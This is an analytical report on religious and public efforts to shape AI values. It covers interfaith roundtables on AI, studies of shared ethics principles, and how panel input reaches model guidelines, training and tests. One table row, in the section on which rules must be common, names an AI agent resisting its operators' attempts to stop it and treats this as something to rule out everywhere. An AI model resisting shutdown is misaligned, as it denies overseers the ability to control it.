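| Paris | 26 June | Held, by the organisers' later count |
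| Nairobi | 13 October | Held |
| Singapore | 4 December | Announced the day before |
| Beijing or Shanghai, Bengaluru, Rome | None given | On published lists, but not in the organisers' count |
| Abu Dhabi | Planned as the final summit | Not held by 3 December |

No draft of the covenant seems to be public. Al Bayan still describes the initiative as a platform to help formulate an ethical framework, and mentions no text for participants to discuss. Paris Guardian's *IAFSC organises meeting tomorrow for 'Faith and AI Compass Covenant' initiative* similarly describes "establishing shared principles" as an aim. If the organisers have a private draft, outsiders cannot tell whether participants have changed it.

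The agenda has varied between cities. Participants in New York discussed what happens when people turn to chatbots for advice, reassurance and moral judgement. The themes in Nairobi included young people's well-being, radicalisation and how AI systems represent African languages and values, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026). The Nairobi participants included the All Africa Conference of Churches, the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya, and Muslim and interfaith leaders.

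Moving between cities lets the organisers hear about problems that a New York meeting might miss. But if a different group attends each time, participants can't reconsider their views after hearing from the others. The series would become a feedback loop only if the rabbis in New York saw the Nairobi comments and responded to them. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the first meeting, told the Associated Press that "Religious communities see priorities differently". The organisers have not announced a survey of participants, but one conducted in all four cities and repeated before the final summit could show whether the discussions have changed those priorities.

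The closed format may help people speak candidly, which matters if a religious leader wants to admit doubts that their own community would criticise. The organisers could publish the objections without names and still protect that candour.

### What the texts cover and what they leave out

The next table compares the principles and recommendations of the four texts. It leaves out passing remarks elsewhere in each document. It also leaves out the Covenant because it has no public text.

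| Subject | Global Ethic | Rome Call | Joint Statement | G20 Interfaith Forum draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Humane treatment of everyone | An overall aim | Yes | Yes |
| Truth and openness | Truthfulness | Transparency | Accuracy and transparency | Accurate answers about religions |
| Privacy | Missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Just economic order | Inclusion and impartiality | Only through "common good" | Free or cheaper AI for poorer countries |
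| Same-sex relationships | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Blasphemy | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Changing religion | Missing | Missing | Missing | Only through freedom of religion or belief |
| Status of AI | Missing | Missing | Missing | No legal personhood |

The three AI texts overlap on privacy, dignity and some form of truthfulness or openness. Secular guidelines on AI list much the same values, so the overlap is weak evidence that religions have moved towards one another.

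The missing subjects are those on which religious bodies are most likely to disagree, both with one another and internally. Leaving them out is sensible in a short text meant to attract many signers, and Küng did the same in 1993. It is harder to defend in guidance for chatbots, because people can ask them about homosexuality, apostasy or insults to a prophet. If the religious leaders do not address these questions, the company will decide the chatbot's answers without them.

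Broad principles sometimes help with subjects they do not mention. The young woman who asks her chatbot how to leave her religion would be safer if the company running it took the privacy principle seriously, even though none of the signers had to say whether she may leave. Broad principles help less with blasphemy. If a user asks for a joke about a prophet, a company could cite human dignity either to refuse, out of respect for believers, or to comply, out of respect for the user's freedom of speech.

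The Article 18 Alliance, a coalition of 38 countries that promotes freedom of religion or belief, shows how quickly support can shrink when a text gets closer to these subjects. Richardson reports that only 12 members signed its 2025 statement on AI, not including the United States. Governments decline to sign for many reasons, including a dislike of regulation, so this does not prove that religion was the obstacle. But the published number lets readers see that most members did not sign, while the religious statements do not show how many declined.

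The venue may also affect what a text can cover. Emirati law makes insulting a religion a crime, so blasphemy could be an awkward subject for a covenant that its organisers hope to conclude in Abu Dhabi.

The G20 Interfaith Forum's draft is the exception in taking a definite position on the status of AI, one that some people would reject. It recommends that AI systems never receive legal personhood, and that companies not design them to mimic persons in ways that let the companies escape responsibility. But this position combines two claims. Someone could agree that companies should be liable for their products and still think it an open question whether a machine could one day deserve moral concern. The forum would learn more by asking participants about each claim separately.

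Some meetings discuss specific situations. ICRD's *AI & Religion* describes a multifaith forum in November 2025 that used scenario-based exercises as well as table conversations. Such exercises could show whether leaders who accept the same principle would have a chatbot do the same thing. But the forum's published themes, such as concern for children and the loss of human relationships, are too general to show this.

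### What contact between religious groups changes

Organisers of interfaith meetings often hope that contact in person will do some good even if the joint statement is bland. Randomised field experiments with ordinary believers partly support this hope, mostly for behaviour and much less for attitudes.

Salma Mousa ran one of the best-known experiments on contact between religious groups in Iraq and published it in 2020 as *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*. She recruited amateur football teams of Christians who had fled the Islamic State, added players to each team, and randomly chose whether a team's newcomers would be Christians or Muslims. The teams then played in leagues for about two months.

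Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award. They were also more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. Because Mousa assigned the teams at random, playing on a mixed team probably caused these differences.

The effects did not extend far beyond football. Players from mixed teams were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event. Their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently either.

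Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren found a similar split between behaviour and attitudes in Nigeria. In a study published in 2018, they randomly assigned young Christian and Muslim men in the city of Kaduna to mixed or single-religion computer classes. After 16 weeks, prejudice was no lower in the mixed classes. But in games where participants could give money to others or destroy it, men from the mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men from the single-religion classes did.

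The difference arose because men in the single-religion classes discriminated more than people who had taken no class. Months with only members of their own religion may have strengthened their loyalty to it. A convener who starts with separate panels for each faith, so that members can speak freely, should therefore check whether members have become less generous towards other faiths before bringing the panels together.

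Neither experiment tested whether Christians and Muslims came to agree on moral questions. A footballer can pass to a teammate, and even vote to give him a prize, without changing his view of apostasy. Contact might make panelists more civil or more willing to meet again, and that could justify the cost of travel.

Even this much may not carry over to a roundtable of senior leaders. The footballers spent weeks working towards a shared goal, while the leaders may spend only a day together. Many leaders also work with other faiths already, so they have less prejudice to reduce. A convener with more willing participants than seats could test this by filling the seats by lot and using the others as a comparison group.

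### Whether the meetings are a distraction

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, doubts that the faith meetings are worth having. "At best it's a distraction," she told the Associated Press in the report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, and at worst the meetings divert attention from things that matter more. She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered that there are none, and is now trying religion to handle grey areas.

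In the same article, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects more specifically that people assume companies will build these systems and ask only how to make them good, when they should be asking whether to build them at all.

The article contains no direct reply from the organisers, but in it Shields argues for the meetings. She says that regulation "can't keep up" and that most people building AI want to do it right. In her view, religious leaders, whose faiths have billions of followers, have experience looking after people's "moral safety" and should have a voice. Direct contact between them and AI developers could therefore influence the technology sooner than a law would.

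So far, this argument is weakest on speed. More than seven months after the New York meeting, the organisers have published no principles that a company could follow or break. Even once they do, a company that ignores a voluntary covenant will face no penalty beyond bad publicity. It is also unclear what the companies have done with the advice they have heard.

Chowdhury's claim that the meetings divert attention is also hard to establish, and her article offers no evidence that companies, journalists or legislators did less about any other problem because of them. Some religious groups are pressing for the kind of binding rules that critics of the industry want. The Georgetown participants asked for enforceable constraints instead of voluntary ones, and the G20 Interfaith Forum's draft supports regulation and a ban on autonomous weapons. Whether a meeting is useful or a distraction can depend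 on whether its participants go on to lobby for a law or only have their photograph taken with a chief executive.

Religious leaders have also taken up Baker's question. Richardson notes that Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders supported a call by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, to ban uncontrollable superintelligence. One of the draft's lead writers was on the institute's staff and so had a reason to highlight this support. But the call came from outside the roundtables. The Covenant's organisers could answer part of the objection by adding to the Abu Dhabi agenda the question of which systems the attending companies should not build, though the companies may not welcome it.

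## Whether agreement on words becomes agreement on cases

Religious statements on AI share many of their values with secular guidelines, and the secular guidelines also resemble one another. The best-known evidence for this comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who reviewed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies and sorted their contents under 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, preventing harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Dignity, which religious bodies often emphasise, appeared in only 13.

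Jobin and colleagues described this as an emerging global convergence. But they did not test whether later documents were more alike than earlier ones, so their result is evidence of overlap rather than convergence. The review also predates ChatGPT and UNESCO's Recommendation.

### How reviewers count shared principles

Jobin and colleagues coded the documents by hand and grouped related words. Their heading "justice and fairness" covers bias, inclusion, diversity, the right to challenge a decision and access to AI's benefits. A reviewer will find more agreement with broader headings because they group different commitments together. If one hospital promised an unbiased chatbot and another promised that patients could appeal against its chatbot's advice, both would count as supporting the same principle.

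Other reviewers use software. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of principles on ten topics. The researchers chose keywords for each topic, then added words that a statistical model rated as similar in meaning. A document counted as covering a topic if any of these words appeared even once. "Education" and "dignity" were both keywords for the topic "humanity", so promises to educate the public and to protect human dignity would look like agreement. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" refers to competition in one document and discrimination in another. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) searched for fragments such as "Secur", which matches both network security and social security.

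The Linking AI Principles project has since grown to more than 100 documents. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) uses it to argue that there is "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". The paper gives no counts and bases this claim on the author's own reading of the project's keyword categories. Eight of the ten shared values it lists were already topics or keywords in the project's 2018 version, so their reappearance is not surprising.

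Younas also observes that many frameworks cite or echo one another, and takes this as a sign that cultures are working out their ethics together. That may be true of some, but a ministry that adapts another body's list to meet a deadline ends up with the same words without any dialogue. When frameworks are copied, the number of documents overstates the number of independent judgements. Even the 84 documents of 2019 include three reports from one American institute, two documents each from Microsoft, IBM and Intel, and two versions of one engineering association's text.

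Rich countries also publish more. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country issued any on its own. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the reviewers accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

The share of documents that mention a value can be much larger than the share of countries whose documents mention it. Suppose ten countries publish eight documents each, all of which mention privacy, and ten others publish one each, two of which mention it. Privacy then appears in 82 of 90 documents (91%), but in documents from only 12 of 20 countries (60%).

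The overlap is still real, since people who build or regulate similar systems face similar problems. But Jobin and colleagues found much disagreement under the shared headings. Some documents called for developers to disclose their source code, while others asked them to disclose how they use data, what a system cannot do or who is investing in it. Many recommended building public trust in AI, but one warned against trusting it too much. The documents also differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

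Principles can also conflict within a single document. The hospital's chatbot may need recordings of patients with regional accents to understand them, but those patients may refuse for privacy reasons. A list that includes both fairness and privacy doesn't settle whether the hospital should press them.

### What people mean by the same value

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts who work on AI or its social effects and know a particular culture well. The experts came from Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy.

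The participants did not reject these values, but many understood them differently from the way AI guidelines usually do:

- **Privacy** often belonged to a family or community as well as to an individual. One participant complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual.
- **Transparency** meant being able to question a system and trust the answer. When farmers asked how an AI tool knew whether it would rain, nobody could explain, and they became uneasy about sharing their data.
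- **Fairness** began with access. A system that treats all its users equally could still be unfair to people without electricity or a smartphone.

These differences would affect what the hospital's chatbot does. Suppose the daughter asks it for her father's scan results. If privacy belongs to the father alone, the chatbot needs his permission to share them, but if it belongs to the family, keeping the results from her might be wrong. A panel could vote unanimously for "protect patients' privacy" without noticing that its members disagree about whether the daughter should get the results.

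The study is good evidence that such readings exist, but it can't show how common they are. Of the 62 people the researchers identified, 14 completed an interview, and seven of the ten countries had only one participant. The researchers asked for definitions "based on your cultural context", which encourages people to look for cultural differences. The study had one American and one French participant, so its contrast with Western views rests largely on what people from elsewhere said about the West. The paper also attributes a remark about Māori families to a participant it lists under Bangladesh, so its country labels may not show where a view comes from.

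Oguine and colleagues did not ask everyone to judge the same cases, either. A Kenyan and an American who define privacy differently might both let the daughter see the results, for instance because her father had taken her to every appointment.

### Which principles people give up for others

People who want every principle on a list may still disagree about which ones to give up. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested this with 829 people recruited online: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each person imagined AI being used for medical diagnosis and treatment, for a bank's assessment of a loan application, or for teaching. They then made 11 choices between two AI systems, each offering four of the 11 principles from the 2019 review.

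The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle. A system's value V is the sum of the weights of the principles it offers, and the chance that someone chooses system A over system B is:

chance of choosing A = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Privacy had the highest average weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Participants most readily gave up solidarity, whose weight the researchers set at 0 for reference, and sustainability (0.016). Freedom and autonomy also had a low weight (0.049). Even the largest difference between average weights, which is between privacy and solidarity, shifts few choices. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other offers solidarity, the formula predicts that 56% of people would choose the one offering privacy.

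Some participants had stronger preferences than the average. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of choice. One group, 13% of participants, cared most about privacy, and for them the same comparison would give 83%. In the largest group, 47% of participants, only responsibility had a weight clearly above zero.

The next table gives the statistically significant shifts from the average weight for three principles.

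| Principle | Shift by use | Shift by country |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Medicine +0.150, banking −0.093, teaching −0.057 | Australia +0.196, China −0.157 |
| Justice and fairness | Banking +0.114, teaching −0.073 | China −0.083 |
| Privacy | None | China −0.153, Australia +0.135 |

For preventing harm, the spread between countries was 0.353 and the spread between uses was 0.243, so country mattered more, though use also mattered a good deal. For justice and fairness, use mattered more than country. Germans did not differ significantly from the average on any principle. A panel that asks only how nations rank their values in general would miss that the same person may rank them differently for AI in a bank than for AI in a hospital.

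The low Chinese weights may partly reflect the method. Participants in China came from a different recruitment platform, and people who answer less consistently produce weights closer to zero whatever they value. Inconsistent answers can't easily explain why the Chinese order also differed, with fairness and transparency ahead of privacy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the 47% without clear preferences trust institutions to oversee AI, but here too the method may matter, because some may just have clicked through quickly.

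The experiment also presented every principle as an attractive feature, such as "User privacy is respected", so nobody had to accept a specific breach. It measured how people trade one label for another. That is closer to a real decision than a list of principles is, but the hospital still couldn't use the results to decide what to do about the daughter.

In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue that researchers should ask which values matter for a particular AI system, because general surveys are a poor guide to how people apply their values. Their experiment suggests a similar problem with AI systems, which can match a country's questionnaire answers and still give no clear view in the kind of writing that users ask for. They asked GPT-4o, now well out of date, to answer survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would.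 When the model had to write something longer, such as an editorial, 29% to 40% of its responses took neither of the two positions on offer.

### Comparing judgements by religion

The most famous international study of moral judgements about AI is the Moral Machine, an online game whose results Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Players decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and made about 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. Most preferred to save more lives and to save people rather than animals. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and players in the cluster that included many Asian countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Players' choices varied very little with how religious they were. The game is now mainly of historical interest because its players were self-selected and few AI systems face such dilemmas, but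 everyone judged the same cases, unlike in most studies of AI principles.

Few recent studies seem to compare judgements on AI cases by religion. The Delphi study of spiritual care found no reliable differences by religious affiliation, but it had very few non-Christian participants.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) comes closest to a large comparison. It uses provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 countries think AI is good or bad for humanity. The group of countries with religious and traditional values was the most favourable to AI, which counts against the idea that religious societies are generally hostile to it. However, someone who thinks AI is good for humanity may still object to a chatbot leading prayers.

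The result also describes groups of countries, not the faith of each respondent. Flanders and Nungsari divided individuals into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them. Secular reasoning was associated with a more favourable view of AI in one group and possibly a less favourable one in another. A convener therefore can't infer a participant's view of AI from her general values, let alone her view of a particular case.

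To separate religion from country, researchers would have to recruit the same religions in several countries. Suppose they ask whether the chatbot should tell the father the truth, and get these invented answers:

| Answered yes | Nigeria | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 60% | 40% |
| Muslims | 55% | 35% |

The gap between countries is 20 points and the gap between religions is 5. A panel with only Nigerian Christians and Indonesian Muslims would find a gap of 25 points and might well attribute all of it to religion.

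### Whether convergence is the wrong aim

Some researchers think conveners should stop hoping for shared values. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, an assumption they find behind much work on AI alignment. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. If so, developers could aim AI at that ethics.

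Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's assumption got different geometries that were just as consistent. Similarly, researchers could drop the assumption of convergence and still have a coherent approach to AI safety.

They give two main reasons for dropping it. First, many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Second, the search for one correct set of values can become coercive, because it treats anyone who holds different values as mistaken.

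They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of society as a large patchwork quilt. Communities with different values are the patches, and conventions and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and legislatures are the stitches. A person who loses a court case may obey the judgment because the process was legitimate, while still believing the judge was wrong.

On this view, AI should follow the norms of the setting it is in. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to have more information about their setting and to keep adapting to feedback. They also want communities to be able to customise the systems they use, and many bodies to share authority over the rules.

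This is a good argument against expecting panels to agree on reasons. It also fits the evidence from parallel national panels, where discussion narrowed the gaps between countries only slightly and not on every question. But disagreements that persist in general can still shrink in particular cases. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information might resolve some disagreements.

The examples offered for a patchwork also show how much agreement on cases it needs. Drivers with different philosophies must still all keep to the same side of the road. So even if panels give up on finding shared values, they are still needed to find rules that people with different values can live under.

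*Positive Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion, though not independently, since it shares an author with the earlier paper and adopts its design principles. It rejects the "naive assumption of global consensus" but lists values that recur in many cultures, including safety, relationships and the ability to make sense of one's life. It concedes that not everyone accepts even these, and that people who do may interpret them differently.

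The paper then argues that developers should anchor AI to values that allow liberty and pluralism, and admits that many people will find the result less than ideal or even harmful. This is more candid than claiming neutrality. But a government that puts social order above liberty could object that pluralism has become the universal doctrine. The paper contrasts its approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values".

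### Why some rules have to be common

Defenders of common rules can reply that some AI behaviour has to be the same everywhere. If nine versions of a model refuse to help create a dangerous virus and a tenth does help, anyone who wants help will use the tenth. The victims may live anywhere, including places that chose a version that refuses.

The risk grows with the number of communities that set their own rules. Suppose 20 communities decide separately, and each has a 5% chance of setting a dangerously lax rule. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

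The reply also applies inside a single community, as with the nineteen-year-old who asks a chatbot how to leave her religion. If her community can customise the chatbot, her parents' religious leaders may have it discourage her or report her. Leibo and colleagues say that communities should respect "broader societal constraints". But in her country those constraints include a law against leaving the religion, so only a rule from outside both her community and her state would protect her.

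Leibo and colleagues accept part of this. They would let the company that provides the underlying model keep fundamental safety guardrails while others adapt the model to each setting. They also recognise that living together often depends on widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many common rules there should be and who should write them. A company that decides alone what counts as fundamental has a great deal of power over the model in every setting.

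A mistake in a common rule affects everyone who shares it. A strict ban on discussing lethal drug doses might prevent some poisonings, but it would also fail every nurse who needs to check a prescription, and no country would have a better rule for the others to learn from. This is a good reason to keep the list of common rules short, and to let communities go beyond a common minimum where stricter rules would do little harm.

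The list should also be specific. *Positive Alignment* includes a table of the harms that AI safety work tries to prevent. Some entries, such as help with biological weapons, describe conduct that almost every government would condemn. Others, such as "privacy", "misinformation" and "discrimination", are words that groups are likely to interpret differently. A panel that adopted the whole table as common rules would agree on cases for some entries and only on wording for the rest.

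The reply shows that some common answers are necessary, but not that people must come to share values, since they can accept the same rule for different reasons.

### Which questions need one answer

A panel can begin to sort its questions by asking who would suffer if a local answer were wrong. There is a strong case for a common rule if those people had no say in the answer. If mainly the user would suffer, the user should usually be able to choose.

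| Question | Where the answer could vary | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May an AI help someone make a weapon that could kill thousands? | Nowhere | One permissive version endangers everyone |
| May it produce sexual images of children? | Nowhere | Children cannot consent, and images cross borders |
| May an AI agent resist when its operators try to stop it? | Nowhere | It could harm people far from the operators |
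| May it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks? | Probably nowhere | People cannot ask for a human if they think they already have one |
| At what age may patients see their results without a parent? | By country | Countries can reasonably set different ages of consent |
| How formal or blunt should it be? | By user and setting | The user can correct a bad guess |
| Which religion's dietary rules should a recipe follow? | By user | The choice mainly affects the person who asked |

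Some questions become easier when a panel splits them up. The chatbot could speak more or less warmly about the faith of the young woman's family depending on what she wants, but whether the company tells anyone that she asked should probably not vary. A joke about a prophet also raises two questions, since an AI could write one for a user in private and still refuse to post it where believers will see it.

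The sorting is not neutral, however. If the hospital let each patient choose how much to hear, that would satisfy the doctor but not the family, who want to spare the patient that decision.

The hospital could ask patients at admission, before there is any bad news, who should receive it. Some families who object to telling a dying man the truth might accept this, because he could choose his children without learning that he is dying. Others would still object. The panel should vote separately on who gets to choose and on what the chatbot says if nobody has chosen, since members who agree on one may well disagree on the other.

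## How panel results reach AI systems and return to the panel

The hospital's panel can vote on what the chatbot should say when a patient hasn't chosen who receives bad news. The vote has no effect on the ward until someone turns it into a written guideline, training data, a test or a product setting. Companies use all four, and a value statement can lose part of its meaning in each.

Participants in the 2025 forum run by Stanford, Meta and other companies supported the statement that AI agents should ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. Suppose a woman whose father is dying writes to a hospital's chatbot in Arabic to ask what the family should arrange. A chatbot that guesses her religion from her language may describe Muslim burial customs, although millions of Arabic speakers are Christians. Under the statement, the chatbot should first ask which customs her family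 follows.

### Written guidelines

A company can add a panel's statement to the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a sentence added to it can affect several stages of development.

Anthropic developed constitutional AI, a method for training models with such documents. In its original form, a model drafts answers, criticises them using written principles and rewrites them. A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and the developer uses these comparisons in further training. To be used in these comparisons, the panel's statement has to become an instruction such as "Choose the answer that asks about cultural norms instead of assuming them."

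The panel presumably wanted fewer wrong guesses, but that instruction rewards asking questions and gives no guidance on when to stop. An answer that asks about the woman's religion could win the comparison even if she has already written that her family is Coptic.

Explaining the reason for a rule can help. Since January 2026, Anthropic's constitution for Claude has mostly explained why the model should act in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) traces most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge (including of the model's setting), or a lack of wisdom in applying good values and knowledge. A model that has learned that language is a poor guide to religion could work out that the Coptic woman has already answered the question. But Business Report (2026) puts the constitution's length at 29,000 words, so a panel would struggle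 to predict the effect of any one sentence.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this route with the public in 2023, in Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers kept the statements with enough support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and rephrased them as instructions for training. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's.

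Anthropic reported that the two lists shared about half of their ideas. The models performed about equally well on language and maths, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The filter for agreement removed some of the hardest questions. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the reverse, but neither statement had enough support across the groups to reach the final list. A chatbot still has to answer people who ask about such conflicts, so omitting both statements left the answer to the model's other training instead of making the model neutral.

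The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its participants were all American and its models were far weaker than current ones. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the model's principles included one from this research, on respect for disability rights.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. It later ran a collective alignment exercise, published that August, in which participants ranked answers instead of writing principles. Their rankings matched the Model Spec well on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, but less well on subjects such as politics and sex.

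OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into new sentences for the Model Spec. In the automated method, an AI model looked for disagreements between participants and the document, proposed changes and tested whether they would reduce the disagreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

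Staff then reviewed every proposal internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the document's order of priority, so public input has the least influence on the rules that override all others.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, includes one of the adopted changes. The change clarifies the Model Spec's policy on political content without reversing it. The earlier version allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group for manipulative purposes. The new version allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that the rule applies to any topic, politician, party or campaign.

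According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI declined or postponed two more ambitious requests. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI did not adopt because it could be used to target individuals politically on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but postponed it until it had done more research and built safeguards.

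Participants might have accepted these reasons if they had heard them. OpenAI concedes that participants judged answers in isolation, for example without weighing erotica against children's safety. The company could have presented its objections to the same people. If support for tailored political content had fallen from, say, 70% to 40% after they read about mass targeting, the panel would have backed the refusal. If support had stayed at 70%, OpenAI could still have refused, but everyone would have known it was overruling the panel.

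### Preference data

A developer can also train a model directly on people's choices between answers, without using the panel's sentence. If all four possible answers to the woman's question assume that she is Muslim, a rater has no way to show that the chatbot should have asked whether she is.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that the answers people choose between are often too alike to reveal the main differences in values around the world. It recommends prompting the model to make its answers differ, and uses this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

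More varied answers still don't reveal why someone prefers one of them. A rater may choose the answer that asks about customs because it is kinder, or only because it is shorter. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe how OpenAI recorded participants' reasons in the collective alignment exercise. For each prompt, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (strongly avoid) to 10 (strongly do), and could add criteria of their own. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

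points = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion

Suppose one participant adds the criterion "Ask which customs the family follows" and rates it 10, while 16 people give "Answer in full straight away" an average of 6. The first gets 10 × 1 = 10 points and the second gets 6 × 2 = 12, because 16 raters carry only twice the weight of one. A lone participant can therefore have a good deal of influence.

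The criteria in this full set often contradict each other, so the researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set called for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, while another called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

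The short version omits both criteria. Its four criteria are a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, factual and cited advantages, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. A model could meet all four without mentioning Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

OpenAI brought back 685 of its original participants for a follow-up study of 982 people, who ranked new answers, including some that a model had rewritten to meet the criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, so they predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's. The feedback loop was partial because the returning participants judged new answers but not the changes to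 the Model Spec.

### Tests

A third route tests the model's behavior without changing the training method. Weval, a system run by the Collective Intelligence Project, turns public priorities into tests consisting of prompts and criteria for judging the answers. For the example statement, the prompt could be the woman's message in Arabic, and the criterion could be that the chatbot asks about her family's customs before describing any.

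A model could pass this test and still be useless to her if it asks the question and then ignores her reply. The Collective Intelligence Project found a similar problem before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical civic questions, often even when the prompt supplied the local context. A good test would therefore have the woman answer and then check whether the chatbot's advice changes.

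Someone also has to mark the answers. Language models can do this cheaply, but the Collective Intelligence Project itself warns that such judges are individually fragile and prone to bias. For Samiksha, a separate set of tests in India, the project and its partners used paid workers as well as language models. They produced more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations. People who speak the language are more likely to notice when a politely worded question is insulting.

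The public can help write the criteria even where people disagree. In the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias in AI. The Collective Intelligence Project reports over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. A developer can apply 107 specific criteria much more consistently than a standard like "unbiased".

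A test changes a model only if the model's developer acts on the result. The Collective Intelligence Project says Weval's evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025, but names no model that changed. The companies may have asked for confidentiality. The organisation also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI among its partners, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

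The Collective Intelligence Project describes its work as a continuous feedback loop, in which public input leads to tests, tests lead to changes in models, and the public responds again. But each of its Global Dialogues has used a new sample of participants, so the people who set a priority in one round don't usually get to judge whether a model has met it.

### Product settings

The fastest route would be for the hospital to add a screen that asks each user for their religion and region, and then send the answers to the chatbot with every message. This would not require changing the model.

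The chatbot would technically be asking about cultural norms, but only by offering a menu of options. A woman who chose "Christian" might still want to follow a custom that her Muslim neighbours share, and her father might want something different. If the product stores her answer, it will keep applying it without asking again. Storing answers can also be dangerous, because the nineteen-year-old who asks how to leave her religion would not want a relative to find a changed setting on her phone.

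Meta's published account of its forums contains one example of a product change. Meta says its forum on bullying in the Metaverse played a direct role in its decision to offer creators on its Horizon platform "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds. The change concerns moderation in virtual worlds, not the values of a chatbot.

Meta reports no comparable result from its later forums on generative AI. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported culturally tailored agents and agents that ask clarifying questions. Meta calls the findings "a helpful perspective" but does not name any feature it added, changed or dropped because of them.

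Meta says that forums often deal with long-term questions, that their influence can be spread over many decisions, and that it will publish updates. Such gradual influence is plausible, since a team may remember a finding when it designs something else two years later. But it is very hard for outsiders to check, particularly if Meta would have built the same feature anyway.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars

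Anthropic's consultations are the most relevant to religion but the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic says it has met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it does not list the groups. It also plans to speak to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

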